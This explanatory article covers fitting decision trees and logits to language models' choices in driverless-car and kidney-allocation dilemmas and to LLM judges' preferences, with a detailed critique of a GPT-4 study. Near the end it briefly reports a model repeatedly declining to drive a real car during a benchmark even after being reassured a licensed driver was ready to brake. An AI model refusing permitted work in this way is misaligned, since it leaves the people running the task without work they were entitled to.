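CART picks the best split at each step without considering later splits, which can make it miss a simple rule. Suppose a language model always saves the younger group, and the researcher records its answers as "first option" or "second option". The recorded answer then depends on the combination of which group is younger and which group the question lists first. In a balanced design, the share of "first option" answers stays at 50% when the data are split on either attribute alone. No first split lowers the impurity, so a program that requires every split to lower it stops without building a tree. Recording the answers as "saved the passengers" or "saved the pedestrians" solves the problem, because which group is younger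 then predicts every choice.

Without a limit, the program would keep splitting until it had fitted the accidents of the data along with the pattern. A researcher can cap the number of levels or require a minimum number of answers in each leaf, and scikit-learn suggests three levels and five answers as starting points. But a cap can stop the tree just before a useful split. This is why CART cuts back a large tree instead, keeping the version with the lowest cost:

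$$R_\alpha(T)=R(T)+\alpha|T|$$

*R*(*T*) is the tree's error rate, |*T*| is its number of leaves, and α is the penalty for each leaf. In the example, the error rate is 0.20 with no splits, 0.20 with only the split on the signal, and 0.12 with both splits. The full tree has a lower penalized error than the tree with no splits if α is below 0.04. The tree with only the signal split never has the lowest penalized error, so pruning keeps the first split only because of the one beneath it.

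Cross-validation sets α. The program divides the answers into, say, ten parts, grows a tree on nine of them, tests its pruned versions on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The error rates of the best few trees often differ only by chance, so many researchers choose the simplest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

### Feature importance

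To calculate an attribute's feature importance, the program adds up the reductions in impurity from its splits, weighting each reduction by the share of answers that reach the split. The signal's reduction is 0.32 − 0.237 = 0.083. The reduction for numbers is 0.125, but only 40% of answers reach that split, so it counts as 0.05. As shares of the total, the signal's importance is 62.5% and that of numbers is 37.5%.

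If the researcher had allowed only one split, the signal would have had an importance of 100% in a tree that never predicts Case 2. An attribute with high importance sorted the choices well, but it may not have changed any prediction. Importance also has no direction, so a language model that protects people who break the law could produce the same 62.5% for the signal. Only the leaves show that this one does the opposite. The order of the splits comes from CART's search, so the signal's place at the top of the tree does not mean that the language model considered it first.

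### Rules a logit misses and trade-offs a tree misses

Trees are good at finding conditional rules. In the example, having more passengers than pedestrians raises the passengers' chance of rescue from 20% to 70% if the pedestrians cross on red, but has no effect if they cross legally. An additive logit cannot represent this rule because it has no interaction terms. A researcher has to specify the right interaction in advance to include it in a logit, whereas CART can find it from the data.

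Trees also handle thresholds well. A language model might save the passengers 90% of the time when they outnumber the pedestrians by at least three, and 10% of the time otherwise. A tree reproduces this jump with one split, while a logit smooths it into a gradual rise. A rule without exceptions leaves a logit with no finite estimate, but it is the easiest case for a tree because one split produces two leaves with zero impurity.

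Xu and colleagues added trees to their study of GPT-4 because a logit might miss interactions and thresholds. Whether these patterns exist depends on the language model and the task. Freedman and Toni compared their additive logit with a much more flexible model that could estimate a separate choice rate for every combination of attribute differences. The flexible model predicted 80.6% of new choices correctly and the logit 80.4%, so accounting for interactions and thresholds barely improved predictions in their tasks.

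A tree represents gradual trade-offs badly because each split concerns only one attribute. Suppose a language model saves the passengers whenever they outnumber the pedestrians, and each group has between one and ten people. If the researcher enters the two group sizes separately, the tree has to split on whether there is more than one passenger, more than one pedestrian, more than two passengers, and so on. It needs at least 18 splits to predict every choice correctly, but a tree with three levels can have at most seven. If the researcher enters the difference between the group sizes, one split is enough.

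The tree's inputs should therefore match the comparison the language model might be making. If the model saves the passengers only when there are at least twice as many passengers as people in the other group, the right input is the ratio of the group sizes. With a logit, the researcher does not need to calculate differences in advance, because equal and opposite weights on the two group sizes produce the difference.

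Trade-offs between two attributes are harder to fix. A language model might weigh each extra person against a certain difference in age, but the researcher cannot combine number and age into one input without already knowing the exchange rate. A logit estimates that rate, while a tree can only approximate it with more steps. The tree's output has no equivalent of the statement that saving the younger group is worth 0.625 of a person.

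A tree also makes the same prediction for every case in a leaf. If the largest group in the data has six people, the tree makes the same prediction for a group of sixty as for a group of six.

### Why importance can mislead

Small changes in the data can produce a different tree. If one legal crossing in the example had gone to Case 2 instead of Case 1, and one illegal crossing had gone to Case 1 instead of Case 2, the legal group would contain 57 choices of Case 1 and 3 of Case 2, and the illegal group 23 and 17. The signal's reduction in impurity would fall from 0.083 to 0.068. The tree would then split first on another attribute if that attribute had a reduction of 0.075, and every later split could change.

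When two correlated attributes carry nearly the same information, the tree splits on the slightly better one, and the other then adds little. In another sample, the tree may split on the other attribute instead. Therneau and Atkinson's program partly compensates for this by assigning some importance to attributes that would have divided the answers in much the same way, so two programs can report different importances for the same tree.

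An attribute with no influence of its own can also appear important because it is correlated with one that matters. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found this bias towards correlated attributes in random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees fitted to different samples of the data. In a full factorial design the original attributes are uncorrelated, but a researcher can reintroduce correlation by adding inputs calculated from them. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave their trees each group's size and fatality risk, and also the estimated number of deaths, which is the product of the two.

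Attributes with many distinct values also have an unfair advantage, because each extra threshold is another chance to fit noise. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 cases with five inputs unrelated to the outcome. Over 1,000 runs, the average Gini importance was clearly higher for inputs with many values than for those with few. The advantage shrinks as the number of answers grows. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer a correction for this bias.

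An importance of zero means only that the tree never split on the attribute. In the one-split version of the example, the number of people has zero importance because the tree stopped before splitting on it, even though this number changes the rate of Case 2 by 50 percentage points when the pedestrians cross on red. An attribute can also have zero importance because the tree split on a correlated attribute instead.

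A tree can also miss rare choices. If a language model saves the passengers in 2% of dilemmas, a tree that never predicts this choice can still be 98% accurate. One remedy is to give the rare choices more weight. If each choice of Case 2 in the example counted four times, the illegal crossings would have a weight of 22 for Case 1 and 72 for Case 2, and even the one-split tree would predict Case 2 there. But the leaf would then show a 77% probability of Case 2, although the language model chose it 45% of the time. A weighted tree helps to find the conditions that make the rare choice more likely, but its probabilities need correcting before anyone reports them.

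### Checking a fitted tree

The researcher should first test how well the tree predicts answers that were not used to build it. If each dilemma was asked several times or in several wordings, all its versions should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise the test score will partly reflect dilemmas the tree has already been fitted to. Freedman and Toni kept the versions of each problem together in cross-validation.

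The example tree's accuracy of 88% should be compared with a baseline, such as the 80% scored by always guessing Case 1. Balanced accuracy makes the comparison easier by averaging the accuracy for each choice. The tree correctly predicts 74 of the 80 choices of Case 1 (92.5%) and 14 of the 20 choices of Case 2 (70%), so its balanced accuracy is 81%. Always guessing Case 1 gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

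To test stability, the researcher can draw a new sample of dilemmas at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and fit the tree again. After repeating this a few hundred times, the researcher can see how often the tree splits first on the signal and how widely the signal's importance varies. The finding is much more reliable if the signal comes first in 95% of the trees than if it comes first in 55%.

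Permutation importance is a second way to measure how much the tree relies on each attribute. As scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* describes it, the program shuffles only one attribute's values among the dilemmas and records how much the tree's performance drops. In the example, shuffling the signal lowers the expected accuracy from 88% to 72%, and shuffling the numbers lowers it to 78%. The researcher can measure the drop on held-out answers, so that an attribute that only helped the tree fit noise is not counted as important.

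Permutation importance depends on the measure of performance. The one-split tree always predicts Case 1, so shuffling the signal leaves the tree's accuracy at 80%. The signal therefore has a permutation importance of zero, although its Gini importance is 100%. The permutation importance would also be zero with balanced accuracy. Log loss would show the signal's contribution, because it depends on the predicted probabilities, which differ between the two leaves. Correlated attributes are a problem here too, because when the program shuffles one, the tree can still get much of the information from the other, and both may look unimportant.

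*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) applied several of these checks to language models acting in social dilemmas. It fitted random forests of 100 trees to scores for the models' moral behaviour, shuffled each factor ten times to measure its importance, and used five-fold cross-validation to report how well the forests predicted the scores.

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) argues that researchers should establish how closely a simple model reproduces a complex one before interpreting it. The paper fitted random forests to the scores that the language model DeBERTa gave to pieces of writing. The forests reproduced between 81% and 95% of the variation in the scores, so any explanation drawn from them leaves out the remaining 5% to 19%. A forest of a hundred trees usually predicts better than a single tree, but it is too large to read as a set of rules.

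### Trees fitted to preferences between responses

Language models are often used to evaluate other models' work by choosing the better of two responses to the same request. In January 2025 Min Li collected such choices from 34 language models on 2,448 pairs of responses and fitted decision trees to find out which qualities of a response predicted them.

The pairs came from *HelpSteer2*, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built to train AI systems on human preferences. Human annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li's trees had at most three levels and used the differences between the two responses' ratings as inputs.

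Li showed each pair of responses in both orders and kept a judgment only if the language model preferred the same response both times. Thirteen of the 34 models were consistent on fewer than half of the pairs, and five on fewer than a tenth. Li dropped models that were consistent on fewer than 20%. Some inconsistency is reasonable when two responses are about equally good and the model cannot declare a tie. Still, the tree for a model that was consistent on 30% of the pairs would describe a rather small and unusual part of its behaviour.

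The tree for GPT-4o closely resembled the one for human judges. Both split first on helpfulness, then on correctness, then on coherence. The tree for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, split first on verbosity. Li also refitted each tree on 100 resampled versions of the data and averaged the importance of each feature. Models that agreed with people relied mostly on helpfulness and correctness, while Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B relied heavily on verbosity. Li concluded that these small models systematically favour longer responses.

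The order of helpfulness and correctness in these trees means little, because Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between the two ratings, so either could replace the other. Coherence was at a disadvantage in sorting the choices because its ratings hardly varied, with most responses already coherent and an average of 3.6 out of 4. Its ratings were also less reliable, since annotators agreed about coherence much less than about helpfulness.

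The finding about verbosity is stronger because verbosity's correlation with helpfulness was only 0.06. But Li did not vary response length while holding other qualities constant, so the small models may have been reacting to something that tends to accompany detail, such as lists or a confident tone.

Li also built a reward model, a system that scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. It estimates the five ratings for each response and passes the differences to a tree, which chooses between the responses. Because this tree makes the decision, its rules describe exactly how the ratings lead to the choice, whereas the tree fitted to GPT-4o's judgments only approximates decisions that GPT-4o made in some other way.

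Li published this work as a web page with code. Later research has used regression instead of trees to study the same question. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, used a language model to identify the concepts that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, and then estimated each concept's influence. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) studied the judgments of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It compared several ways of extracting 32 features from numerical representations of the responses, so the researchers did not have to decide in advance which qualities to rate.

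## What the two methods found when GPT-4 chose between passengers and pedestrians

Xu and colleagues (*Travel Behaviour and Society*, April 2025) put 13,122 versions of one driverless-car dilemma to GPT-4 and fitted both a logit and a decision tree to the answers. They concluded that GPT-4 puts pedestrians first but also takes account of expected deaths, age, gender and jaywalking. The published numbers support parts of this conclusion, but other parts rest on a misreading of the coefficients or on features of the dilemma that were the same in every version.

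### The dilemma and the prompt

The brakes of a driverless car fail. In Case 1, the car swerves into a concrete barrier, which harms the passengers and leaves the pedestrians unhurt. In Case 2, it keeps going and hits the pedestrians, and the passengers survive. Each group has two, four or six members. Children and young people (defined as ages 5 to 29) make up none, half or all of each group, and so do females. Each passenger has a 20%, 40% or 60% risk of dying. Pedestrians have a higher risk, at 40%, 60% or 80%, because people on foot are more vulnerable. The pedestrians either cross legally or jaywalk.

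The unequal risks make the design favor saving the pedestrians. A group's expected deaths, its size multiplied by its risk, average 1.6 for passengers and 2.4 for pedestrians. Hitting the pedestrians causes more expected deaths in 51 of the 81 combinations of sizes and risks, hitting the barrier causes more in 19, and the other 11 are ties. A chooser that only minimized expected deaths would therefore save the passengers in at least 3,078 of the 13,122 scenarios, or 23%.

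The team adapted its first prompt from the Moral Machine and tried it on 100 random scenarios. Over five rounds, the team checked whether the answers were consistent and easy to interpret, and had a language model improve the prompt's wording. In the final prompt, written in English, the team told the model being tested to act as the car's decision-maker, consider multiple factors at the same time, and give its choice with a brief explanation.

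That instruction could itself have made the answers depend on more attributes. The scenario is also ambiguous about risk. Xu and colleagues describe Case 1 as killing the passengers, yet no passenger in the design has more than a 60% risk of dying. A model that treated the deaths as certain would compare group sizes, while one that used the percentages would compare expected deaths.

### Why only one model gave usable weights

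The team tested five models: the June 2023 version of GPT-4, three OpenAI models from 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini), and Mistral AI's Mistral Large, released in February 2024. All five answered every scenario. Mistral Large and GPT-4o Mini always saved the pedestrians, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o nearly always did.

The team could not fit a logit to Mistral Large or GPT-4o Mini because a logit has no finite estimate for a model that never changes its answer. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed their answers so rarely that their estimates were statistically insignificant. GPT-4 was the only model that saved the passengers often enough for a logit to relate its choices to the attributes.

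Xu and colleagues attribute the general pattern to an inherent tendency to minimise overall harm by protecting the people at greater risk. The choices of Mistral Large and GPT-4o Mini do not fit this explanation. Both models saved the pedestrians in all 3,078 scenarios where the passengers stood to lose more lives, and in all 1,458 where each passenger faced a higher risk than each pedestrian. In the most lopsided scenarios, they accepted 3.6 expected passenger deaths to avoid 0.8 expected pedestrian deaths. Regardless of how they discussed harm in their written explanations, the rule "always choose Case 1" describes all their answers.

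The article also reports that more capable models are better at imitating ethical reasoning, and it ranks GPT-4 as the most sophisticated of the five. But GPT-4 was the oldest of them, and the article describes GPT-4o as better at complex reasoning. By that description, GPT-4o was more capable than GPT-4 yet gave more uniform answers. Five models are also too few to establish such a correlation.

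### The fitted weights

The table combines the logit and tree results for GPT-4. A positive coefficient makes saving the passengers more likely. The third column, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how much the log-odds of saving the passengers change when an attribute goes from its lowest to its highest level. The calculation for a group's size holds that group's risk at its middle level, and vice versa.

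| Attribute | Logit coefficient | Change in log-odds across the range | Tree importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −10.117 | – | – |
| Number of passengers | 0.530 | +2.50 | 0 |
| Passengers' fatality risk | 10.178 | +4.45 | 0.009 |
| Passengers' expected deaths | 0.239 (not significant) | included in the two rows above | 0.235 |
| Share of passengers who are young | 2.192 | +2.19 | 0.154 |
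| Share of passengers who are female | 1.161 | +1.16 | 0.022 |
| Number of pedestrians | −0.082 (not significant) | −2.19 | 0 |
| Pedestrians' fatality risk | −4.984 | −3.24 | 0.016 |
| Pedestrians' expected deaths | −0.777 | included in the two rows above | 0.303 |
| Share of pedestrians who are young | −0.596 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Share of pedestrians who are female | −0.769 | −0.77 | 0.018 |
| Pedestrian behaviour | 2.662 | +2.66 | 0.243 |

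Suppose six young female passengers at 60% risk are in the car and two older male pedestrians at 40% risk are on the road. With percentages entered as fractions and the behaviour variable at 0, the utility of saving the passengers is:

$$-10.117+0.530(6)+2.192+1.161+10.178(0.6)+0.239(3.6)-0.082(2)-4.984(0.4)-0.777(0.8)=0.60$$

This gives a probability of 0.65. If the behaviour variable is 1, the utility rises to 3.27 and the probability to 0.96. These passengers have every advantage the design allows, so no other scenario has a higher fitted probability. In an intermediate scenario, with four people in each group, half of them young and half female, and each risk at its middle level, the probability of saving the passengers is below 0.01 at either value of the behaviour variable.

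The coefficients also indicate that GPT-4 saved the passengers in about 4% of its answers, or roughly 500. This figure comes from averaging the published formula over the whole design, which works because a logit with a constant always reproduces the share of each choice in the data used to fit it. Everything the two methods found about GPT-4's sensitivity to age, gender or risk comes from comparing these answers with the other 12,600.

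Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 "emphasizes protecting females, children, and young individuals". The signs of the coefficients are consistent with this, but youth had a much larger effect for passengers than for pedestrians. Making all the passengers young raised the log-odds of saving them by 2.19, while making all the pedestrians young lowered those log-odds by only 0.60. The 95% intervals for the sizes of the two effects are far from overlapping. Making all the passengers young had about the same effect as adding 3.5 passengers at 40% risk. The young category includes people up to age 29, so the result does not show any special concern for children.

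### The coding of pedestrian behaviour

The behaviour variable separates pedestrians who cross legally from those who jaywalk, but the article is inconsistent about which group is coded as 1. The methods section describes the variable as "whether pedestrians are jaywalking", which suggests that 1 means jaywalking. The description of the decision tree, however, treats values above 0.50 as law-abiding.

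The coefficient of 2.662 multiplies the odds of saving the passengers by about 14 when the variable for the pedestrians' legal status is 1. If 1 means jaywalking, GPT-4 was much more likely to hit pedestrians who were breaking the law than those who were obeying it. If 1 means law-abiding, the finding is reversed.

Jaywalking is the more likely meaning. The team writes in its discussion that GPT-4 and other models often blame pedestrians for jaywalking, which makes sense only under that coding. Takemoto's first Moral Machine study used the same version of GPT-4 and found that favoring people who obey the law was among the model's three strongest preferences. Checking the raw answers, which the team offers on request, would settle the matter. Until then, the size of this effect is much more certain than its direction.

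### Group size and the constant

Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4's choices depended on the number of passengers but not on the number of pedestrians. They suggest that GPT-4 may protect pedestrians in most scenarios regardless of how many there are. Their evidence is that the coefficient on the number of pedestrians, −0.082, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

But the logit also includes the pedestrians' expected deaths, which are the product of their number and their risk. With this interaction in the formula, −0.082 is the effect of one more pedestrian when the risk of death is zero, and no scenario had a pedestrian risk below 40%. The effect of one more pedestrian at any other risk is:

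$$-0.082-0.777\times\text{risk}$$

At 60% risk, each extra pedestrian lowers the log-odds of saving the passengers by 0.55, so going from two pedestrians to six divides the odds by about nine. One more passenger at 40% risk raises the log-odds by 0.63. GPT-4 therefore responded to the sizes of the two groups to a similar degree, and the authors' suggestion that it may have followed different strategies for different group sizes is unnecessary.

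The interaction also changes what the coefficients on risk mean. The coefficient of 10.178 is the effect of raising the risk to each passenger from 0% to 100% when the car has no passengers. With four passengers, the effect is 11.1, so a realistic rise of 20 percentage points adds 2.2.

The article's abstract lists the estimated number of deaths as a significant influence on GPT-4, but in the logit this is true only of the pedestrians' deaths. The coefficient on the passengers' expected deaths is 0.239, with a 95% interval from −0.68 to 1.15. GPT-4 did not necessarily ignore how many passengers would die, because the separate coefficients on their number and risk already account for most of that. Number, risk and expected deaths overlap so much that the logit cannot estimate their separate effects precisely. Even so, both risk coefficients are clearly different from zero, which would not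 be expected if GPT-4 had considered only the difference in expected deaths.

The constant of −10.117 is the log-odds of saving the passengers when there are no passengers, no pedestrians and no risk to anyone. The authors take it as support for their hypothesis that GPT-4 has a built-in ethical stance in favour of pedestrians, but this interpretation needs care because the constant depends on where each scale starts. If the team had measured every attribute from the middle of its range, the same fitted model would have had a constant of −6.4 and made exactly the same predictions.

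GPT-4 leaned heavily towards Case 1, saving the pedestrians, even when the two groups were alike. If both groups have four people, half of them young and half female, and everyone faces a 60% risk, the fitted probability of saving the passengers is 0.4% when the behaviour variable is 0 and 5.5% when it is 1.

### The tree's two routes to saving the passengers

According to the tree, GPT-4 saves the passengers under two sets of conditions. In the first, the passengers' expected deaths exceed 2.00 and the pedestrians' are at most 1.00. In the second, the passengers' expected deaths exceed 3.00 and the pedestrians' are at most 2.80, with a further split at 1.40. Both sets also require that more than 25% of the passengers are young and that the behaviour variable is above 0.50.

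Xu and colleagues write that such numbers show the models' decision thresholds, but the exact values come from the experiment's design and the software. Because group sizes and risks had only three levels each, the passengers' expected deaths could only be 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.4 or 3.6. The thresholds of 2.00 and 3.00 are midpoints between neighbouring values. The pedestrians' expected deaths could only be 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2, 3.6 or 4.8, and the thresholds of 1.00, 1.40 and 2.80 are also midpoints. Any cut-off between 2.4 and 3.6 passenger deaths would have sorted the answers as well as 3.00 did. The 25% threshold for young passengers only separates groups with no young passengers from groups in which half were young.

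The first route requires the pedestrians' expected deaths to be 1.00 or less, which is true only of two pedestrians at 40% risk. GPT-4 sacrifices this pair to save four passengers at 60% risk, or six at 40% or 60%. The second route requires the passengers' expected deaths to be above 3.00, which is true only of six passengers at 60% risk. To save them, GPT-4 sacrifices any group of pedestrians except four at 80% risk or six at 60% or 80%. On both routes, at least half the passengers are young and, on the likelier coding, the pedestrians are jaywalking.

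The two routes cover at most 432 scenarios, or 3.3% of the design. In each of these scenarios, saving the passengers avoids at least 1.2 expected deaths. GPT-4 departed most readily from its usual answer under these conditions. It was far from minimising expected deaths, which would have meant saving the passengers in at least 3,078 scenarios.

The tree and the logit seem to give conflicting results for several attributes. The number of passengers has a significant coefficient in the logit but zero importance in the tree. The tree had expected deaths as an input, and one split on expected deaths replaced several splits on size and risk. The share of young pedestrians also has zero importance, because the tree never split on it. Its coefficient in the logit is clearly different from zero, but its effect across the full range was the smallest of any attribute.

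The authors compare GPT-4's decision tree with those for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The most important input was the share of young pedestrians for GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.408, and expected pedestrian deaths for GPT-4o, at 0.467. Five inputs had zero importance in each of these two trees, compared with three in GPT-4's. The authors infer from this that GPT-4 bases its choices on a broader range of factors.

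However, the other two trees predict Case 1 everywhere, so they contain no conditions for saving the passengers. Their importances show only which attributes helped to sort a few exceptions. A tree usually finds fewer useful splits when it has fewer exceptions to sort, so GPT-4's list of attributes could be longer because it chose to save the passengers more times. The order of a tree's splits comes only from the fitting procedure, although the authors also suggest that this hierarchy reflects the sequential logic of a language model's reasoning.

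### What Case 1 always meant

In all 13,122 scenarios, the option that saved the pedestrians also made the car swerve, came first in the question and was labelled "Case 1". A model that favoured any one of these features would have tended to choose that option. The study therefore cannot show how much of GPT-4's tendency to choose it, or of the other models' near-total uniformity, came from concern for pedestrians.

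The paper suggests that public discussion has long stressed how vulnerable pedestrians are, and that the models may be applying a principle of justice that humans struggle to follow consistently. This explanation is possible, but a model that always picks the first option would have given the same answers in this experiment.

Xu and colleagues point out that Takemoto also found a stronger preference for pedestrians in GPT-4 than in people. Takemoto's study had a similar weakness, because its scenarios also tied the case numbers to the choice between passengers and pedestrians and to the choice between swerving and staying on course, as Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*.

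Still, if GPT-4 favoured the pedestrians in both studies, a fixed preference for one case number cannot fully explain the results. Saving the pedestrians means choosing Case 2 in Takemoto's example but Case 1 in the later study. When Oh and Demberg balanced the cases, the same version of GPT-4 chose Case 2 more often than Case 1 (59% versus 33% of the time). A similar preference would have worked against the pedestrians in the later study. But saving the pedestrians means swerving in both dilemmas, so a preference for swerving could still explain both results.

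The weights on the other attributes are more reliable. Age, gender, group size, risk and pedestrian behaviour varied independently of one another, and the order of the cases did not change with any of them. A constant bias towards Case 1 would therefore shift the logit's constant but not these weights. The weights are evidence that GPT-4 responded to the attributes under this prompt, although a different order or wording could have changed how strongly it did so.

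The authors acknowledge other limits. Their forced choices simplify real traffic and leave out the intentions of road users and the ethics of low-risk driving. They fitted the logit to only one model and wrote the prompts only in English, although they worked in Korea. They warn that jaywalking rules differ between places and can be unclear, so a model that counts jaywalking against pedestrians may treat them unfairly. They describe the results as a snapshot of a changing field.

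### How well the fitted models describe GPT-4

The article reports no log-likelihood or pseudo-R-squared for the logit, and no accuracy for the tree on either the answers used to build it or new ones. The standard errors it reports do not measure how well the logit predicts GPT-4's choices.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because always predicting Case 1 would be right about 96% of the time. Two more informative measures are the share of passenger-saving answers that the tree finds and the share of its passenger-saving predictions that are correct. The tree's 432 scenarios are close in number to the roughly 500 answers that the logit implies, but they may not be mostly the same scenarios.

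The article also does not report the temperature setting or any repeated runs of the main experiment. Without repeats, nobody can tell which of GPT-4's exceptions it would make again. The authors argue that responses under varied conditions capture an intrinsic variability like that of one person deciding on different occasions, but only repeats of the same question could measure this variability.

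### Repeating the study on current models

All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and no repeat of the full experiment on newer models appears to have been published as of December 2026. The closest study is Takemoto's 2026 comparison of 75 model configurations, most of which came out in 2024 and 2025. Each configuration answered 5,000 or 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios, and Takemoto measured how far its nine average effects were from those of human respondents. A tenfold increase in model size reduced this distance by about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, especially among smaller models. But Takemoto did not fit a logit or a tree to the individual choices, and the scenarios did not specify fatality risks.

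Newer models do sometimes change their answers when the people at risk change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. This is only one dilemma, but it suggests current models may vary their choices enough for a logit to be useful.

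A repeat should first separate the features that Case 1 combined. Half the scenarios should list the pedestrians' deaths first. Independently, half should place the barrier straight ahead, so that swerving kills the pedestrians and staying on course kills the passengers. Crossing both changes with the original attributes gives 52,488 scenarios, but a balanced random sample of a few thousand would be enough to estimate the main effects. Oh and Demberg recommend both this kind of balancing and testing several wordings of the prompt. One wording should leave out the instruction to consider multiple factors.

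The attributes also need levels that make the choice difficult. Passengers and pedestrians should have the same range of risks, and some scenarios should set ten passengers against one pedestrian. If a model still never saves the passengers, the researcher can report that rule or use token probabilities.

Measuring each attribute from its middle level would give the constant and the group-size coefficients a direct meaning. The researcher should also publish how every variable was coded, ask each question several times at a stated temperature, and test both fitted models on scenarios not used to fit them.

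In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) extended the approach to everyday situations such as merging onto a freeway or passing a cyclist. They asked GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models to choose between aggressive, neutral and conservative actions, and analysed the choices with an ordered logit, a version of the method for answers with a natural ranking. Prompts in Chinese and French led to more assertive driving than prompts in English, with the strongest effect in French, which is a reason to vary the language as well. The results also held when they adjusted the standard errors to allow for related answers.

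Finally, a repeat of the study should record which scenarios led to a refusal and analyse refusals as a separate outcome, even though the original five models never refused. In *DrivingBench* (2026), which tested whether AI models could drive a real Toyota Corolla, GPT-6 Astra often declined to drive during development, while GPT-5.6 Sol drove consistently with the same prompts and tools. Telling GPT-6 Astra that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake did not help. If a model refuses mainly when children are at risk, leaving those scenarios out would distort the estimated weight on age.

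## The view that fitted weights show stable priorities

The most ambitious reading of a fitted logit is that its weights measure the language model's priorities. On this view, the passengers' age, relative to their number, would affect GPT-4's choices about as much in new dilemmas as it did in the ones used to fit the logit.

If fitted weights show stable priorities, a model's choices should be consistent, and weights fitted to some of them should predict the rest. Differences between models should also follow a pattern, for instance by developer or size. Good evidence supports much of this. For example, Freedman and Toni's logits predicted about 80% of choices on new problems. It is much harder to show that the same priorities would guide a model outside the test.

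### Moral Machine profiles

Kazuhiro Takemoto's group has put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models in three successive studies. Each study calculates nine AMCEs per model, one for each factor in the original survey. Together these form a profile, and its distance from the human profile is:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

Here *m_k* is the model's AMCE for factor *k* and *h_k* is the human one.

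In the 2023 study, Takemoto gave 50,000 scenarios each to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4. The largest effects for GPT-3.5 favoured bigger groups, humans over pets, and females over males. PaLM 2 most strongly favoured pedestrians over passengers, while Llama 2 tended to favour passengers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to the human profile, and PaLM 2 was furthest from it.

The next study, by bin Ahmad and Takemoto, covered 52 models. The table shows some of its approximate AMCEs. A positive number means the model favoured the group named first.

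| | People over pets | Pedestrians over passengers | Fit over unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | above 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | above 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

These differences are far too large to be sampling noise in 10,000 or more answers. Some profiles, such as GPT-4's between March 2023 and January 2024, also hardly changed from one version of the model to the next. But GPT-3.5's AMCE for sparing people who obey the law fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to about zero in later ones.

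Gemini 1.5 Flash's preference for pedestrians over passengers went from −0.7 to 0.7 in a single update. Some or all of this apparent reversal of priorities could have come from a new tendency to answer "Case 2" instead of "Case 1". The scenarios followed the design of the 2023 study, which, as Oh and Demberg pointed out, tied the case numbers to the choice between passengers and pedestrians. The effects of age, gender and fitness do not have this problem.

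An updated model is a different network, so a changed profile does not show that either version lacked priorities. But a profile measured in March may not describe the product sold under the same name in June.

The 75 configurations in Takemoto's January 2026 study had between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Distance from the human profile fell with size *S* according to a power law:

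$$D\propto S^{-0.10}$$

With this exponent, halving the distance requires a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance (both on logarithmic scales), and larger models clustered more tightly around the trend. Release date explained no further variation once size was included, although nearly all the models came out within two years, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

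This orderly pattern does not necessarily mean that larger models have more humanlike priorities. A model that answered at random would have nine AMCEs of zero, at a distance of about 1.1 from the human profile. Noise pulls AMCEs towards zero, so a small model with the same priorities as a large one may be further from the human profile only because its answers are less consistent. Takemoto leaves open whether larger models are converging on a shared moral outlook or just becoming more consistent.

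### Who gets the kidney

A second setting is useful because driverless cars are an odd basis for conclusions about moral priorities in general. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had an age (18, 32, 55 or 90), a number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis (0 to 2) and a number of dependents (0 to 2). Nine of the 14 questions varied only one attribute, and the other five set attributes against each other. The models answered the whole set 60 times.

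When only one attribute differed, the models generally matched the human majority on age and drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched it much less reliably on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred patients with more dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from the human choices once age and drinking varied too.

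Each model nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Across the 14 questions, the share of answers that went against the majority choice ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The human share was 17.3%, but it reflects disagreement between individuals, each of whom may be quite consistent.

A second experiment used every pairing of eight patient profiles, which combined two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of health. The 289 human participants generally put age first, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health.

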